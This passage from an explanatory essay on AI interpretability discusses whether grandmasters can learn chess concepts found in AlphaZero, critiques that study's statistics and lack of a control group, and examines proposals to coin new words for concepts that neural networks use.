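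Four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each received three or four concepts, different from the others', with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new ones. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

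| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoked a pawn move and then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, and AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn move, White would have been lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two afterwards.

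The results are encouraging but don't establish that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula, so the average is less than three standard errors from zero, not seven. If each grandmaster had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16.

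The study also had no control group. Studying AlphaZero's solutions might have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. They could have tested it by teaching other grandmasters with random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student network. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

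The method also depended on exceptional students. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because people learn best what lies just beyond their ability, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. An amateur might learn nothing from the same puzzles. Similarly, a patient who wants to know why a network diagnosed melanoma can't be expected to train as a dermatologist to understand the explanation.

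What a network learns may also vary between training runs. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the four networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two strongly favoured a different one. Many experts consider the two replies equally good. People who learn a concept from one network should therefore check whether it helps them understand another.

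### Coining a word for a model's concept

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples and never received names for them. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, and note that a truly new concept may need a new term. Without one, a player who recognises the concept in another game has to refer back to the puzzles to describe it.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words for concepts that a network uses but people lack. They argue that a good word is general enough to use often but specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be useful, while "thing" applies to almost everything and so conveys little.

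Hewitt and colleagues also think that new words would make researchers less likely to see human concepts where there are none. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". They would label its concept sentiment with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. Researchers would still have to find out how it differs, perhaps by examining the cases where the neuron's output and human judgments differ most, as McGrath and colleagues did with Stockfish's score.

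Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model's vocabulary so that people can use it in ordinary sentences when they write prompts. A language model represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that the network takes as input. Hewitt and colleagues learn the new word's embedding from preference data, which records which of several responses is preferred, and leave the model's own weights unchanged.

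The paper demonstrates this with three words. One makes the model follow a constraint on the length of its response, and another makes its responses more varied. Both teach the model a human concept. Only the third, which stands for the model's own standard of a good response, can teach people a concept the model uses, as an explanation must. A user can put this word in a prompt and study the responses to learn what meets that standard.

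A word like this doesn't explain anything by itself, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. If the model's responses became longer and more formal whenever the word appeared, a user could wrongly conclude that the model favours long, formal responses. As in the torch problem, length and formality might only accompany whatever the word stands for. To find out, the user would have to predict how the model rates new responses, including short, formal ones.

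Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems that outperform people are likely to widen the gap between the systems' concepts and people's. They are replying to the objection that larger models will come to share people's concepts without any new words. One result from McGrath and colleagues fits their view. During training, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. This is weak evidence, because the network may still have encoded the concept in a form that a linear model could not detect.

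### How much can be put into words

Another objection is that people can describe any new concept with the words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but argue that the descriptions could be too long to use. They ask readers to imagine describing a house every time instead of writing "house". A new word helps if the concept comes up often enough to justify learning the word. AlphaZero's bishop detour may be such a case, since players already knew the individual ideas and only the combination was new.

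Some conditions may be too complex for this to help. Suppose a decision depends on ten yes-or-no features, all of which have names. These features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible rules for which combinations lead to "yes". A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows only 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, so almost none of the rules can be described in 20 words.

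If a rule takes a long description to state, coining a word for it would not make it easier to explain, because users would still need that description to understand the word. Networks learn regularities, so the rules they use are probably much simpler than most rules of this kind, but they may still not fit into a sentence.

The network may also not be using a general property that a word could name. Some of the vectors in the chess study applied to a single position, so a word for one of them would only be a name for that position. Hewitt and colleagues mention that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a language model's response. An engineer could trace the arithmetic behind one such change, but the result might not apply to any other prompt. In that case, saying that the response depended on an accident of wording would explain it better than any concept.

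These cases are hard to tell apart in practice. If people learn from examples to recognise new cases, there is something to name, even if nobody has a word for it yet. If another network can learn it from examples but people can't, it may be too complex for them, or they may need better teaching. If neither can learn it, there may be no general concept, or the researchers may have used the wrong method. Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts that a single direction in the activations can represent, and they assumed one concept per plan, although a plan may combine several.

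The teaching test rejected 97.6 per cent of candidate concepts, but it excluded a candidate if no available student was unfamiliar enough with it, so ordinary chess concepts could be among those rejected. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be put into words. Some of the unexplained patterns in AlphaZero's later layers may be ideas that a strong player could learn, while others may help the network's calculations without corresponding to anything a player could recognise on the board.
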